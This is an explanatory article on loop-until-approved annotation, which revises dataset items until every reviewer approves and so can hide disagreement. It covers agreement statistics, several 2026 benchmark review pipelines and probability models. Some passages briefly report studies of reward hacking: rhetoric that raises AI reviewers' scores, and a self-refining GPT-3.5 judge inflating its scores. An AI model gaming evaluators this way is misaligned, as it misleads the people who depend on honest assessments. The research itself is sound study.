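# Loop-until-approved annotation and the disagreement it can hide

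## What is loop-until-approved annotation, and what disagreement could it hide?

Loop-until-approved annotation is a way of building datasets for training and testing artificial intelligence (AI). Someone drafts an item, such as a question with its answer, a task with its scoring rules, or a pair of AI responses to compare. Reviewers approve it or send it back, and the team revises and resubmits it until every required reviewer approves. Teams work this way because first drafts contain mistakes that would mislead everyone who later uses the dataset. As a side effect, every item ends up with full approval, including the items the reviewers once disagreed about.

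In an invented example, a team is collecting medical questions with reference answers. One question is "I'm 68 and my knee hurts after gardening. Can I take ibuprofen?" The annotator (the person or model that gives an item its label, score or answer) writes, "Yes. Take 400 mg with food, up to three times a day." Three doctors, Ames, Bell and Cole, are the reviewers, who each approve the item or send it back. They work separately and cannot see each other's votes.

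Ames approves. Bell rejects the item because the question leaves out whether the patient has kidney disease or takes a blood thinner, and either could make ibuprofen dangerous. Cole also rejects it, but because Cole thinks nobody should give a dose to an older stranger and the answer should send the patient to a pharmacist or doctor before the first tablet. The first-round votes, which reviewers give independently before any discussion or revision, are therefore one for and two against.

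The annotator adds "I have no other illnesses and take no other medicines" to the question. Bell approves, but Cole rejects the item again. In the second revision, the annotator adds "If the pain lasts more than a week, see a doctor" to the answer, and all three approve. The item enters the dataset with three approvals out of three.

The revision resolved Bell's objection by adding the patient's missing history. It is less clear why Cole approved, because Cole wanted a consultation before the first tablet and the new sentence puts it a week later. Cole may have decided the compromise was sound, or may have been tired of reading about the same knee for the third time, and the three approvals would look the same in either case.

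A user of the dataset would like to know the item's support, which is the share of qualified reviewers who would approve it, or choose a given label for it, if asked independently. The first-round votes are a very small sample of the support for the first draft. The final votes don't sample support for the final draft in the same way, because the team kept asking the same three doctors until all of them said yes. Even with all three approving, the share of a hundred other doctors who would approve the final version could be 95 or 60.

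The loop also changed three different things. The first revision changed the question, so the dataset no longer contains one from a patient whose history is unknown, which is the kind people usually ask. The second changed the label, which is the answer, score or category that the dataset attaches to the item. Cole's mind also changed at some point, which can happen without any edit, for instance when a colleague points to a line the reviewer had skipped.

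Some dataset builders use loops of this sort. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed 298 publications about text datasets made with human annotators and found that 12% described correcting items repeatedly until the quality was sufficient. The builders of *DataSpace* (2026), a test set for AI agents that analyse data, repeat discussion, repair and rechecking by the same reviewers until they reach consensus.

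### Other ways disagreement leaves a dataset

The most common alternative is the majority vote, in which the team keeps the label most people chose and discards the others. On the first draft of the ibuprofen item, two rejections would have outvoted Ames. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans judge political images, Sirotkina (2026) says voting is popular because engineers built annotation platforms to output a single label and later projects kept the habit. Yet a model can train just as well on a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer, and the change takes about one line of code.

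Under adjudication, one further person or panel settles the matter. A senior physician might read the objections and rule for Bell and against Cole. (Some authors use the word more widely. For Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, adjudication is any way of arriving at the final annotation, voting included.)

Teams can also delete what people disagree about. *Metag* (2026), a dataset that links action items from the review of a manuscript to the corresponding edits, gave each action item to two annotators and kept only the edits that both marked. The two marked exactly the same set 37% of the time. This rule removed every edit that only one annotator marked, whether it was a mistake or a good catch. Other teams drop whole items when disagreement passes a threshold, which tends to make the remaining dataset easier and less varied.

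It is hard to say how often each method is used. Among the labelling datasets in the 2023 survey, 34% used majority voting and 14% had skilled annotators settle the labels by hand, but for 46% the publication did not make the method clear. A later and larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP). It found that papers often leave out both adjudication and agreement values, but cautions that researchers may have adjudicated labels or measured agreement without reporting it.

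Unlike all of these, the loop replaces a dissenter's vote with a new one. After a majority vote, the raw file still holds the two-to-one split, and a reviewer whom an adjudicator overrules has not withdrawn the objection. In a loop, the dissenter votes again on a revised draft, and unless the team saved the old vote, even the raw file holds three approvals. Saving it helps only partly, because the old vote was about a draft that is no longer in the dataset.

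### Why reviewers disagree, and what a revision can cure

How much this matters depends on why the reviewers disagreed. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, stress that problems that look identical in the results can need different remedies. For approval loops, it is enough to distinguish accidental mistakes, unclear instructions, missing information, and differences of judgment or values.

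The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, such as when a reviewer misreads 400 mg as 4,000 mg or clicks the wrong button. The interviewees mostly described good-faith mistakes, caused by tiredness or shortcuts such as judging a text's mood by its keywords. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that is probably genuine uncertainty about close calls. Reviewers can correct their slips by looking again, and annotators can correct theirs when they revise.

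When instructions are unclear, careful annotators can apply the same rule and choose different labels. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a sentence begins "Berlin decided", and one annotator marks Berlin as a location while another marks it as an organisation, because the instructions don't cover city names that stand for governments. Rewriting the sentence would settle the disagreement over that item but not over similar ones, so it is better to fix the instructions. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) describes a loop that does this. Experts annotate, the team revises the instructions, and the same experts annotate again until they agree well enough. The team then applies the final instructions to the whole dataset. This loop can also override somebody's view, but it does so through a written rule that others can read and contest.

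The gap Bell found was missing information. The same problem arises when a text contains a slur that members of the insulted group have reclaimed, because whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it. A revision can supply the missing fact if somebody knows it. Otherwise, the item as it stands has no determinate answer, and Harvey and colleagues suggest processing the data again or leaving the item out. Making up the fact, as the annotator did for the ibuprofen question, produces a clean new item but leaves the original question unanswered.

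Annotators can also disagree because their judgments or values differ. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, imagine annotators who are sorting factual from evaluative religious speech and have to label the sentence "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" They expect people to disagree about it, partly depending on where they come from, without anyone having made a mistake. An edit could resolve that disagreement only by turning the sentence into a different one.

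Researchers differ on whether better instructions help here. Harvey and colleagues list clearer instructions and a refined set of categories among the possible remedies for subjectivity. Kraus and Kroll warn against defining vague concepts exhaustively, and retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked so hard for agreement on television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Both have a point. An instruction such as "follow the national prescribing guideline" would settle which standard the doctors should apply and make Cole's vote predictable. But Cole would still think the answer unwise, so a dataset meant to record what doctors think would misstate Cole's opinion.

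How common each cause is depends on the subject. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness, and had a linguist assign each tweet a main cause. Subjectivity accounted for 1,699 of them (66%), ambiguous wording such as sarcasm or metaphor for 503, missing information for 360, and carelessness for 12. The last figure is low partly because the original project had screened out careless workers, and the linguist inferred causes from the tweets without questioning the workers. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. Still, if the proportions are roughly right, revision would have helped little with most of these tweets.

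For *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reviewers flagged or rejected 12 of the 96 tasks they sampled. Seven had ambiguous instructions, and five had reference answers that missed a stated requirement. Revision can fix all of these problems.

Resolvable disagreement ends when someone corrects a mistake, supplies a missing fact or clarifies an instruction, while persistent disagreement remains among careful, informed people even after that. Sirotkina draws nearly the same distinction but calls it a continuum and notes that many items contain both kinds. In the ibuprofen item, for example, Bell's objection was resolvable, but Cole's, as far as anyone can tell, was persistent.

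### Measuring agreement

Teams usually sum up disagreement in a single number. The plainest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Its weakness is chance. Two reviewers who each approve nine items in ten will often coincide even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer approves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The table gives invented counts for Ames and Bell, voting on 100 items at a time.

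| | Mostly good drafts | Mixed drafts | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Only Ames approves | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only Bell approves | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both reject | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Po | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Pe | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| κ | −0.11 | 0.60 | undefined |

In the first column each doctor approves 90 items of 100. By chance both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Pe is 0.82 and the impressive 80% is slightly worse than luck. In the second column each approves half, Pe falls to 0.50, and the same 80% yields a kappa of 0.60. The last column is what a loop leaves behind. Percentage agreement is 100% because the procedure does not stop until it is, and kappa comes out as zero divided by zero. Agreement has to come from the first-round votes to mean anything, and the *EvoCowork* team accordingly measured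 it on independent judgments, before adjudication. (They used Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that can handle more than two reviewers and missing votes.)

There is no natural threshold for a good kappa. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* recommends at least 0.8, while the 2023 survey calls all such cut-offs arbitrary. For comparison, the *Metag* annotators reached 0.369 on whether an action item had led to any edit. A high kappa shows only that annotators are consistent with one another. They may share a misreading, as Harvey and colleagues point out, or, like the UCLA coders, follow a rulebook that fits the subject badly.

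### Where the votes end up

Some of these judgments shape how AI systems behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of AI responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score new responses, and those scores guide the AI's training. If a team revised and re-reviewed the comparisons until everyone agreed, the reward model would learn from data with no record of anyone preferring the other response.

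A fully approved dataset may therefore contain many items that reviewers improved, like Bell's, and an unknown number like Cole's, where the objection disappeared but its cause may remain. When does a loop remove the record of disagreement without fixing the item?

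## How do real pipelines run the loop, and what do they record?

Five benchmarks from 2026 differ in who revises an item, who votes on the new version, and whether the team keeps the first votes. One of them also gives enough numbers to work out how often its reviewers disagreed before any revision.

### Four reviewers and 89 tasks

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, describe how they reviewed the Task Alignment Benchmark, which tests AI agents that work through a computer's command line. They had taken 89 existing tasks, removed some details from each instruction, and put those details where the agent would probably come across them (the cue), next to an irrelevant request (the distractor). This rewriting easily goes wrong, for instance when the cue restores something other than what the team removed. Four team members, all computer science researchers, therefore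 reviewed every task.

The reviewers worked independently in a web application that showed the old and new instructions side by side. For each task they answered five questions with yes, no or unsure. The first two were whether the shortened instruction kept the original goal and lost only specific details, and whether the cue accurately restored those details. The other three were about different versions of the distractor, for example whether one version was completely unrelated to solving the task. Reviewers had to explain every "no" or "unsure" in a written comment, and a task with even one such answer failed that reviewer's check.

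Once all four reviewers had submitted their comments, the first author read them, revised the failed tasks and sent each revision back to the reviewers who had objected. The cycle repeated until all reviewers confirmed that the problem was solved.

In the first round, 29 tasks passed with all four reviewers and 54 with at least three, so 25 passed with exactly three. Three tasks passed with none of the four. The remaining 32 passed with one or two reviewers, but the published counts don't show how many passed with one and how many with two.

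These numbers are enough to estimate how often two reviewers gave a task the same verdict. Four reviewers form six pairs, so 89 tasks give 534 pairs of verdicts. If all four agree, all six pairs match. If three pass a task and one fails it, only the three pairs among the approvers match. A two-two split leaves two matching pairs.

| First-round result | Tasks | Matching pairs per task | Matching pairs in total |
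|---|---|---|---|
| All four pass it | 29 | 6 | 174 |
| Three pass it | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| One or two pass it | 32 | 3 or 2 | 64 to 96 |
| Nobody passes it | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| All tasks | 89 | | 331 to 363 |

Pairwise agreement was therefore between 331/534 and 363/534, or about 62% and 68%. Chance alone would produce much of that. If all 32 uncertain tasks split two-two, reviewers passed 72% of the tasks they saw, and people who passed tasks at that rate without reading them would agree 59% of the time. If all 32 had a single approval, the pass rate was 63% and chance agreement 53%. Kappa, calculated from the pooled votes, lies between 0.06 and 0.32. (This version for several reviewers is known as Fleiss' kappa.)

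The reviewers agreed more on individual questions than these figures suggest. Because one doubtful answer failed a task, two people could answer four of the five questions identically and still count as disagreeing. Even the question about the cue, the most contested one, got only 32 noes and 38 unsures in 356 reviews. But two reviewers who failed the same task counted as agreeing even if they objected to different things.

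After the loop, agreement was 100%, as the stopping rule guarantees. Revisions went back to the dissenters, but the published procedure has no step in which reviewers who had already approved vote again. Of the 60 tasks that at least one reviewer failed, 57 also had at least one approval. For those 57, the unanimous result seems to combine some reviewers' approval of the first draft with others' approval of a later one. If a revision satisfied the dissenter but introduced a new fault, the earlier approvers may never have seen it.

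Reviewers can also approve a task despite having reservations. They failed tasks in between 101 and 133 of the 356 reviews, but 149 reviews contained written comments, so at least 16 comments, and perhaps as many as 48, came from reviewers who approved the task. Some of these comments may have been trivial, but the approval counts don't distinguish approvals with comments from those without.

### Who decides that an item is finished

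In the Task Alignment Benchmark, each dissenter had a veto. *DataSpace* also gives its reviewers a veto, but collects their first votes more carefully. Each item has a question, a folder of files and a reference answer in table form. At least two reviewers from a pool of eleven experts first solve the task themselves, without seeing the reference answer or each other's work, and note where in the files they found their evidence. The software locks each reviewer's solution before showing that reviewer the reference answer.

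Each reviewer then marks the reference answer as a match, a mismatch or unsure, and writes the scoring settings, such as how far to round numbers and whether row order matters. The task passes only if all its reviewers accept the answer and have written identical settings, so two experts who agree on every value in the table but not on whether row order matters must still discuss the task. They argue from evidence in the files instead of taking a vote, and a separate repairer then changes as little as possible. The same reviewers check the new version independently, and this repeats until they agree or the team removes the task.

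This fixes one weakness of the other procedure, because all the final approvals are for the same draft. But by the second round, each reviewer has read and discussed the other's objections.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give one person the decision on each draft task in *SaaS-Bench*, which tests agents on business software such as accounting and customer-management programs. An AI model drafts a task, and an expert called the Challenger looks for faults in it. A senior expert, the Refiner, then adjudicates within the loop, reading the criticism and accepting the task, rejecting it or returning it with instructions. A serious fault always leads to revision or rejection, but the Refiner can accept a task over a milder objection even if the Challenger still holds it. Many tasks took two or three rounds, and the team capped the number of rounds. Experts then scored the surviving drafts against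 a rubric and carried out the tasks themselves to see whether they worked.

In *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an AI reviewer checks each task before human reviewers do. Professionals write the tasks, each made up of five successive work assignments. The AI reviewer follows the benchmark team's criteria, runs the whole task, and returns suggestions with one of five verdicts, from Strong Accept to Reject. The author may revise and resubmit until the verdict is at least Accept. Two randomly chosen people then review the task independently, and if either refuses it, it goes back to the author.

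The published procedure doesn't specify whether a rejected task returns to the same two reviewers. If it does, their second votes have the same limits as in *DataSpace*. If it goes to a new pair, they won't have voted on the task before, but an author who keeps resubmitting may eventually draw two lenient reviewers.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that reverses the roles, with an AI model raising the objections and people ruling on them. The benchmark, from Microsoft, tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Part of it is a set of 120 expert questions, each with a grading checklist of about 45 statements that a good answer should contain. The model flags statements that look repetitive, vague or otherwise hard to grade. An expert, who may be the checklist's author, keeps, rewrites, splits, merges or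 deletes each flagged statement. An independent reviewer then reruns the AI check on the revised checklist and resolves any remaining flags. The checklist usually settles after two or three rounds.

| Benchmark | Who revises | Who reviews again | When it stops | Can items be dropped? | Which votes the review account gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Alignment Benchmark, Mavali and colleagues | The first author | The reviewers who objected | All reviewers confirm that the problem is solved | Not as part of the review loop | First-round totals |
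| *DataSpace* | Separate repairers | The same reviewers | All accept the same version and write identical settings | Yes | None |
| SaaS-Bench, Shi and colleagues | The AI drafter and experts, on the Refiner's instructions | A Challenger, then a Refiner | The Refiner accepts or rejects, or the rounds run out | Yes | None, only the survival rate |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | The task's author | The AI reviewer and two people, perhaps not the same two | The AI's verdict is Accept or better, and both people accept | No rule given | None |
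| Office Comprehension Benchmark, Shaik and colleagues | The checklist's author or a peer | An independent reviewer, with the AI check | No flags remain | Yes, single statements | None, only the usual number of rounds |

Only *DataSpace* clearly requires all of an item's reviewers to approve the same final version. In the other pipelines, "the reviewers approved it" can mean that the last dissenter relented, that a senior colleague was satisfied, or that an AI model flagged no further problems.

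### What happens to an item that keeps failing

A team that can drop items doesn't need to persuade every dissenter. Shi and colleagues kept 45% of their candidate tasks. The finished benchmark has 106 tasks, so they probably started with about 235 and discarded about 130. The *DataSpace* team also removes tasks that it cannot repair and records a reason for each removal.

The Task Alignment Benchmark's review loop had no such exit. All 60 tasks that drew an objection were revised until the dissenters were satisfied. The reviewers were also authors, so anyone who kept objecting would have delayed their own paper. Nothing in the published account suggests that a reviewer gave way for that reason, but the arrangement makes it harder to rule out.

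Dropping items also changes what kind of work a benchmark covers. The *SaaS-Bench* rubric gives a task the lowest mark for verifiability if the expected result is vague or subjective, such as "write a reasonable document". The *Continual Learning Exam* asks authors to specify one unambiguous outcome for each grading criterion, and *DataSpace* reviewers check that each question has a unique answer. If competent professionals would reach different but equally good results on a task, it therefore has to be narrowed or left out.

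That is a reasonable choice for a test that a computer has to score, and it makes persistent disagreement less likely in the remaining items. But an agent that does well on such a benchmark has shown that it can reach a specified result, which is only part of most professional jobs.

### What the loops are for

These teams have good reason to worry about small faults, because one bad line in an answer key can make a whole task impossible. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent passes an assignment only if it satisfies every item on the grading checklist, and the checklists average 26.9 items. If 1% of the items were wrong and the errors were scattered at random, roughly a quarter of the assignments (1 − 0.99^26.9, or about 24%) would contain a fault that could fail a perfect answer. Such a fault could also keep an agent from later assignments, because an agent must pass one assignment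 to reach the next.

*DataSpace* is just as strict. It counts an answer as correct only if the complete table matches, so one wrong cell in the reference answer would make every correct submission fail. With scoring this strict, publishing unrevised first drafts would be a poor way to respect disagreement.

The Task Alignment Benchmark and the Office Comprehension Benchmark provide the clearest evidence that review catches real faults. In the Task Alignment Benchmark, reviewers often found that the cue didn't match the details missing from the instruction. Anyone can check for this fault by comparing the two texts, and the first author could correct it by rewriting one of them, so much of the initial disagreement was probably resolvable.

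Shaik and colleagues print examples of faulty statements, mostly with their corrections. They list eight kinds of fault, some of them clerical. Two statements in one checklist made the same point about a cybersecurity standard, so an answer that mentioned it once would have scored twice. Another statement gave credit for saying that a company's board had three members, which was already in the question. Others were about the answer's layout, such as requiring an introductory paragraph.

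One checklist statement originally required the suggestion that a social programme should raise the share of participants achieving self-sufficiency from 18% to 35% over five years. That target was one expert's example, and many others would have been just as good, so the revised statement asks for any concrete, measurable goal with a timeframe.

Another correction went in the opposite direction. The statement "Defines attack surface properly" was too vague to grade because it didn't say what a proper definition was. (An attack surface is the set of points through which an intruder could get into a system.) The new version says that the attack surface includes any endpoint that can authenticate to the organisation's resources. Graders can now apply the statement consistently, but it settles a question on which experts might differ, so a security expert who prefers another definition will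 lose the point.

Review can also miss faults that reviewers aren't asked about. During their analysis, Mavali and colleagues removed six of the 89 tasks because an AI model could solve them from the shortened instruction alone, which made the cue unnecessary. The review was supposed to cover whether the cue was necessary, but on that point reviewers were asked only whether it restored the missing details accurately, so they could truthfully say yes and approve a task that didn't work. The team found this fault by running a model on the tasks, and a fifth or sixth reviewer with the same five questions might not have found it.

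### What the teams write down

Most of these procedures produce more information than the finished dataset contains. The review software for *DataSpace* keeps the fullest record, logging every assignment, submission, discussion, repair and removal, with the person responsible, the version of the task and the time. Later entries don't overwrite earlier ones, and finalising a repair preserves the previous version. An old vote therefore stays attached to the draft it was about, and anyone checking whether an objection led to a real repair would need that link.

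*DataSpace* says this log can supply statistics on agreement, repairs and acceptance after repair, but its account of the review includes none of them, and the description of the public release doesn't list the log. A user who downloads a task can see that it passed review, but not whether it passed at once or after four rounds of disagreement.

Publishing even a few totals can be useful. The three in the Task Alignment Benchmark were enough to place first-round agreement within six percentage points, and the number of tasks with exactly two approvals would have made the figure exact. To show which tasks were contested, a team would need to publish the first-round votes for each task, ideally with the comments and the draft they referred to.

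Some teams do publish agreement figures, but for a later stage. The *Continual Learning Exam* uses an AI grader to mark submissions and compares it with people on 732 checklist items. The people labelled the items independently, then resolved their disagreements, and the grader matched the resulting labels 96.86% of the time. That is a strong result for the grader, but it doesn't show how often the people had agreed with one another at first. The score would mean something different if two people had initially split on one item in ten rather than one in a hundred.

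Shaik and colleagues likewise report how often their AI graders agree. Three models judge whether an answer contains each statement on the checklist, and the majority decides. Any two of them reach the same verdict as the full panel on 78% to 89% of the statements, with a kappa between 0.58 and 0.77. The account of how experts revised the checklists gives no agreement figure for the experts, so readers can't tell how many of them thought a given statement belonged on the checklist.

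For some questions in the same benchmark, two experts did work separately at first. One wrote the question and an ideal answer. The other answered it independently and then combined the two answers into a single reference, choosing between them or finding a compromise where they differed. This is a sensible way to write a better answer, and comparing the two original answers would reveal disagreement, but the combined answer alone does not show where the experts differed.

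The design of the review software affects whether reviewers' votes are independent. *DataSpace* reviewers cannot see a colleague's judgment until they have locked their own. Showing it earlier might help them notice slips sooner, but the second reviewer would then be responding to the first as well as to the item. If their votes matched, the saved votes would not show whether the second reviewer had made a separate judgment or just gone along with the first.

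## What does approval prove if review repeats until it is given?

Most users of a dataset see only the final approvals, so it matters how much those approvals prove on their own. One way to find out is to calculate how often a review loop would approve items whose support is already known.

### If nobody edits the item

Suppose an item has support p. In each round the team draws k new reviewers, who vote independently, and the item passes if all of them approve. If anyone rejects it, the team changes nothing and draws another k reviewers. The chance of passing in any one round is p^k, so the chance of having passed by round n is

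1 − (1 − p^k)^n

If 60% of reviewers would approve an item and two must approve it, the item has a 36% chance of passing in the first round and an 89% chance of passing by the fifth. It is still just as contentious. A new pair of reviewers would split over it 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and both reject it another 16% of the time.

| Support | Passes in round 1 | Passes by round 5 | Passes by round 10 | A new pair splits |
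|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 18% |
| 60% | 36% | 89% | 99% | 48% |
| 30% | 9% | 38% | 61% | 42% |

Any item with some support passes given enough rounds. Using more reviewers only delays this. With four reviewers instead of two, an item with 60% support passes 13% of the time in round one and 50% of the time by round five.

In a hypothetical pool, half the items are strong, with 90% support, and half are weak, with 50%. If two reviewers vote once, 76% of the items they both approve are strong. If the team allows up to five rounds, the figure drops to 57%, not much better than picking items at random. Only about 1% of the items that first pass in round five are strong, so publishing the number of rounds each item took would give users much of the lost information, even if the team published nothing else, at least if it made no edits.

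Real verdicts are less independent than this. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied AI judges that check other models' answers. A judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, won approval from at least six of eight judges. If reviewers always repeated their first verdict, asking them again would never change the result, so the formula overstates how quickly repeated review by the same people or models leads to approval. Because judges share mistakes, an answer can also have high support and still be wrong. A wrong answer that six of eight judges accept has 75% support, and a new panel of similar judges would probably approve it too.

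### Sending it back only to the dissenters

Real loops rarely draw new reviewers each time. Mavali and colleagues, for example, returned each revision to the reviewers who had objected. In a simple model of this, k reviewers vote once, and those who approve are finished. Each dissenter sees the item again in every later round and concedes with probability c, which here means only that a no becomes a yes although the item is unchanged. After m further rounds, the chance that everyone has approved is

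[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)^m]^k

Suppose each of four reviewers has a 60% chance of approving at first, and each dissenter has an even chance of conceding in every later round. The chance of unanimous approval starts at 13% and rises to 41%, 66% and 81% over the next three rounds. With four new reviewers in every round, the chance of having had a unanimous round by then would be only 43%. Returning to the dissenters is faster because the team keeps the approvals it already has.

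This can happen even if no reviewer is easily swayed. If the dissenters voted afresh each round, with the same 60% chance of approving as anyone else, the figure would be 90% after three more rounds.

AI reviewers' scores seem to fluctuate this way. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review 120 conference submissions and thousands of rewrites that kept the science but changed its presentation. Papers with low original scores tended to gain from a rewrite, and papers with high scores tended to lose. Even rewrites that made a paper sound more cautious about its novelty raised the lowest scores on average. We would expect this pattern if very low scores are partly bad luck. A loop reviews items again if they were rejected by chance, but never rechecks those approved by chance.

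A team can require rejected work to change before it can be approved. In the project behind *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), AI agents translate mathematics into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the authors approve or reject certain choices the agents make. A rejection stands until the disputed text changes, but any change seems to be enough to reopen the question, even one that doesn't address the objection. *DataSpace* instead sends a repaired task back to everyone who reviewed it before, so reviewers who approved the earlier version can reject the new one.

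### When the edit works

Usually the team does edit the item, and a good edit raises p itself. Suppose adding a missing fact raises an item's support from 60% to 95%, and the four reviewers then vote on the new draft with no inclination to give way. The probability that all four approve is 0.95^4, or 81%, the same as after three further rounds in the concession example.

| | Dissenters concede | The edit repairs the item |
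|---|---|---|
| Support for the first draft | 60% | 60% |
| Support for the final draft | 60% | 95% |
| All four original reviewers end up approving | 81% | 81% |
| Four new reviewers would all approve | 13% | 81% |
| At least nine of ten new reviewers would approve | 5% | 91% |

The final votes on the two items are identical, so they cannot show which item was repaired and which passed because dissenters conceded. First-round votes cannot show this either, because both items began with the same support, but they do show which items are worth checking. The number of rounds is a weak clue. A repaired item often passes at the next vote, while concession tends to take longer, but very compliant dissenters (conceding seven times out of eight) would also bring the unanimous approval rate to 81% after one more round.

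The most direct test is a fresh blind panel of reviewers who took no part in building the item and see neither its history nor each other's votes. Two reviewers can't establish much about a single item, since both would approve an item that only 60% of reviewers support more than a third of the time. But two per item may be plenty to assess a whole dataset. Across 100 approved items, a team would expect about 190 approvals out of 200 if support averaged 95%, and about 120 if it averaged 60%.

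Hiding the revision history from a judge can change its scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge while it revised college application essays five times. The judge, which could see earlier drafts and feedback, gave the revised essays much higher scores than human raters did, and the human scores fell for the last version. Without the history, the same model gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and both models are now obsolete, but the comparison separates the effect of the history from the effect of using an AI judge.

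Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, combined a reviewer that has no memory of earlier rounds with an outside check. Their AI system revised 30 conference submissions, most of them rejected, and a second AI reviewer, whose output the reviser never saw, scored every version. Both reviewers' scores rose, which is evidence of real repair, although some of the changes may simply appeal to AI reviewers in general. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was done, but only 2 of 18 in the ideas. If a loop like this had continued until every objection disappeared, the objections to the ideas would be the first to check for concession rather than repair.

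Independent panels can differ sharply when the standard is a matter of judgment. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two committees each, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions has to make closer calls than someone checking an answer key, so these rates don't carry over to datasets. But the 24 papers show that a second panel may disagree even when the first was unanimous.

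### When there is a right answer

Some loops produce a completely new draft after each rejection. If drafts are either correct or faulty, more rounds help only up to a point. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined AI systems that generate answers until a checking model accepts one. As the number of attempts grows, the share of correct answers approaches the checker's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. Let q be the chance that a draft is correct, t the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct draft, and f the chance that the reviewer accepts a faulty one. Then

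precision = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

If 60% of drafts are correct and the reviewer accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of faulty ones, 82% of accepted drafts are correct (0.54/0.66). Extra rounds get more items accepted, but the share that are correct stays at 82%. If an item is hard and only 10% of its drafts are correct, the same reviewer's approval is right only 25% of the time (0.09/0.36). Hard items also take more rounds, because the reviewer accepts 36% of their drafts instead of 66%. A draft approved in a late round is therefore less likely to be correct, even if the reviewer is equally careful in every round.

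This calculation assumes that drafts don't improve between rounds, but useful feedback would raise q. It also treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or from models of the same family. An AI reviewer can therefore be least reliable when it checks work by a model from its own family.

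Automatic acceptance tests also miss some faults. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers rated 30 randomly chosen tasks from AI-built coding benchmarks that had already passed such tests. They rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Four of the poor tasks were unclear or left out necessary details. The tests could miss such faults if the faults lowered every model's pass rate equally. Only one engineer rated each task, so the sample gives a rough failure rate but doesn't show how much engineers would disagree.

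### Fourteen sections and thirty reviews

*FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real loop in enough detail to apply these ideas to it. AI agents translated a large body of group theory, a branch of algebra, into Lean. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but it cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the book. An AI reviewer therefore compared each translation with its source and either accepted it or returned a list of findings. The 14 sections of one part of a book took 30 rounds and 16 rejections.

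| Round | Sections reviewed | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the rise. If every review had the same chance of acceptance, 16 rejections would leave three or fewer sections accepted on first review only about 2% of the time. Differences in difficulty would lower the acceptance rate in later rounds, because the easy sections pass early and the hard ones remain. Either the translations or the reviewer's strictness probably changed between rounds.

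The obvious explanation for eventual approval is that the translations improved, since the translator could act on the reviewer's findings. In a pilot test on ten other translation tasks, people judged six translations correct without review, seven when the reviewer returned only "accept" or "reject", and nine when it also explained its findings. All ten were correct when the reviewer used a checklist that another agent had improved using earlier failures. Ten tasks are few, but the results suggest that explanations helped more than another attempt did.

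The acceptance rates would also rise if the reviewer became more lenient. The reviewer started every round with a fresh context, so having seen a section before could not affect its verdict. But the team updated its checklist during the project, so later reviews may have applied a different standard. The translator did keep the findings, and could have learned to avoid the faults this reviewer noticed while leaving others in place. Approval would then have become easier to get even if the reviewer was no more lenient. The fresh context also meant that the reviewer could not check whether the translator had answered an earlier objection, and had to find any remaining fault again.

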